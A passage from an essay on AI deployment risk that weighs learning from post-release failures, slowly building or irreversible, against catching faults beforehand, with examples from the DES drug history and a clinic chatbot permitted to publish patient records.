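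For stocks that build up slowly, the case for learning by deployment still holds if the developer notices the fault early in the build-up and before passing it on to the next model. The developer then has to weigh the harm that continues after withdrawal against what it learned, and budget for repair. It can sometimes find the fault before the harm appears. With DES, nobody knew what to look for in a healthy child, but a programmer can find an insecure login check long before an intruder does. A developer that samples its model's outputs some weeks after release and checks what has become of them can learn in two months what would otherwise have taken two years. Where it can't do this, because the effects are private or look like ordinary life, a delay like the one with DES is realistic, and releasing models in quick succession multiplies the harm.

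Single unrecoverable losses refute the claim that failures do little harm. People other than the victims can still learn from these losses, but that is a poor justification if the developer could have learned the same lesson without them. The clinic didn't need to lose a patient's record to discover that its chatbot had permission to publish it. Developers can also learn from near misses, trials with invented records and failures with lower stakes, provided these resemble the loss they fear. If a loss could be large enough to leave nobody to apply the lesson, the developer has to obtain that evidence before release, because evidence from the release might come too late.
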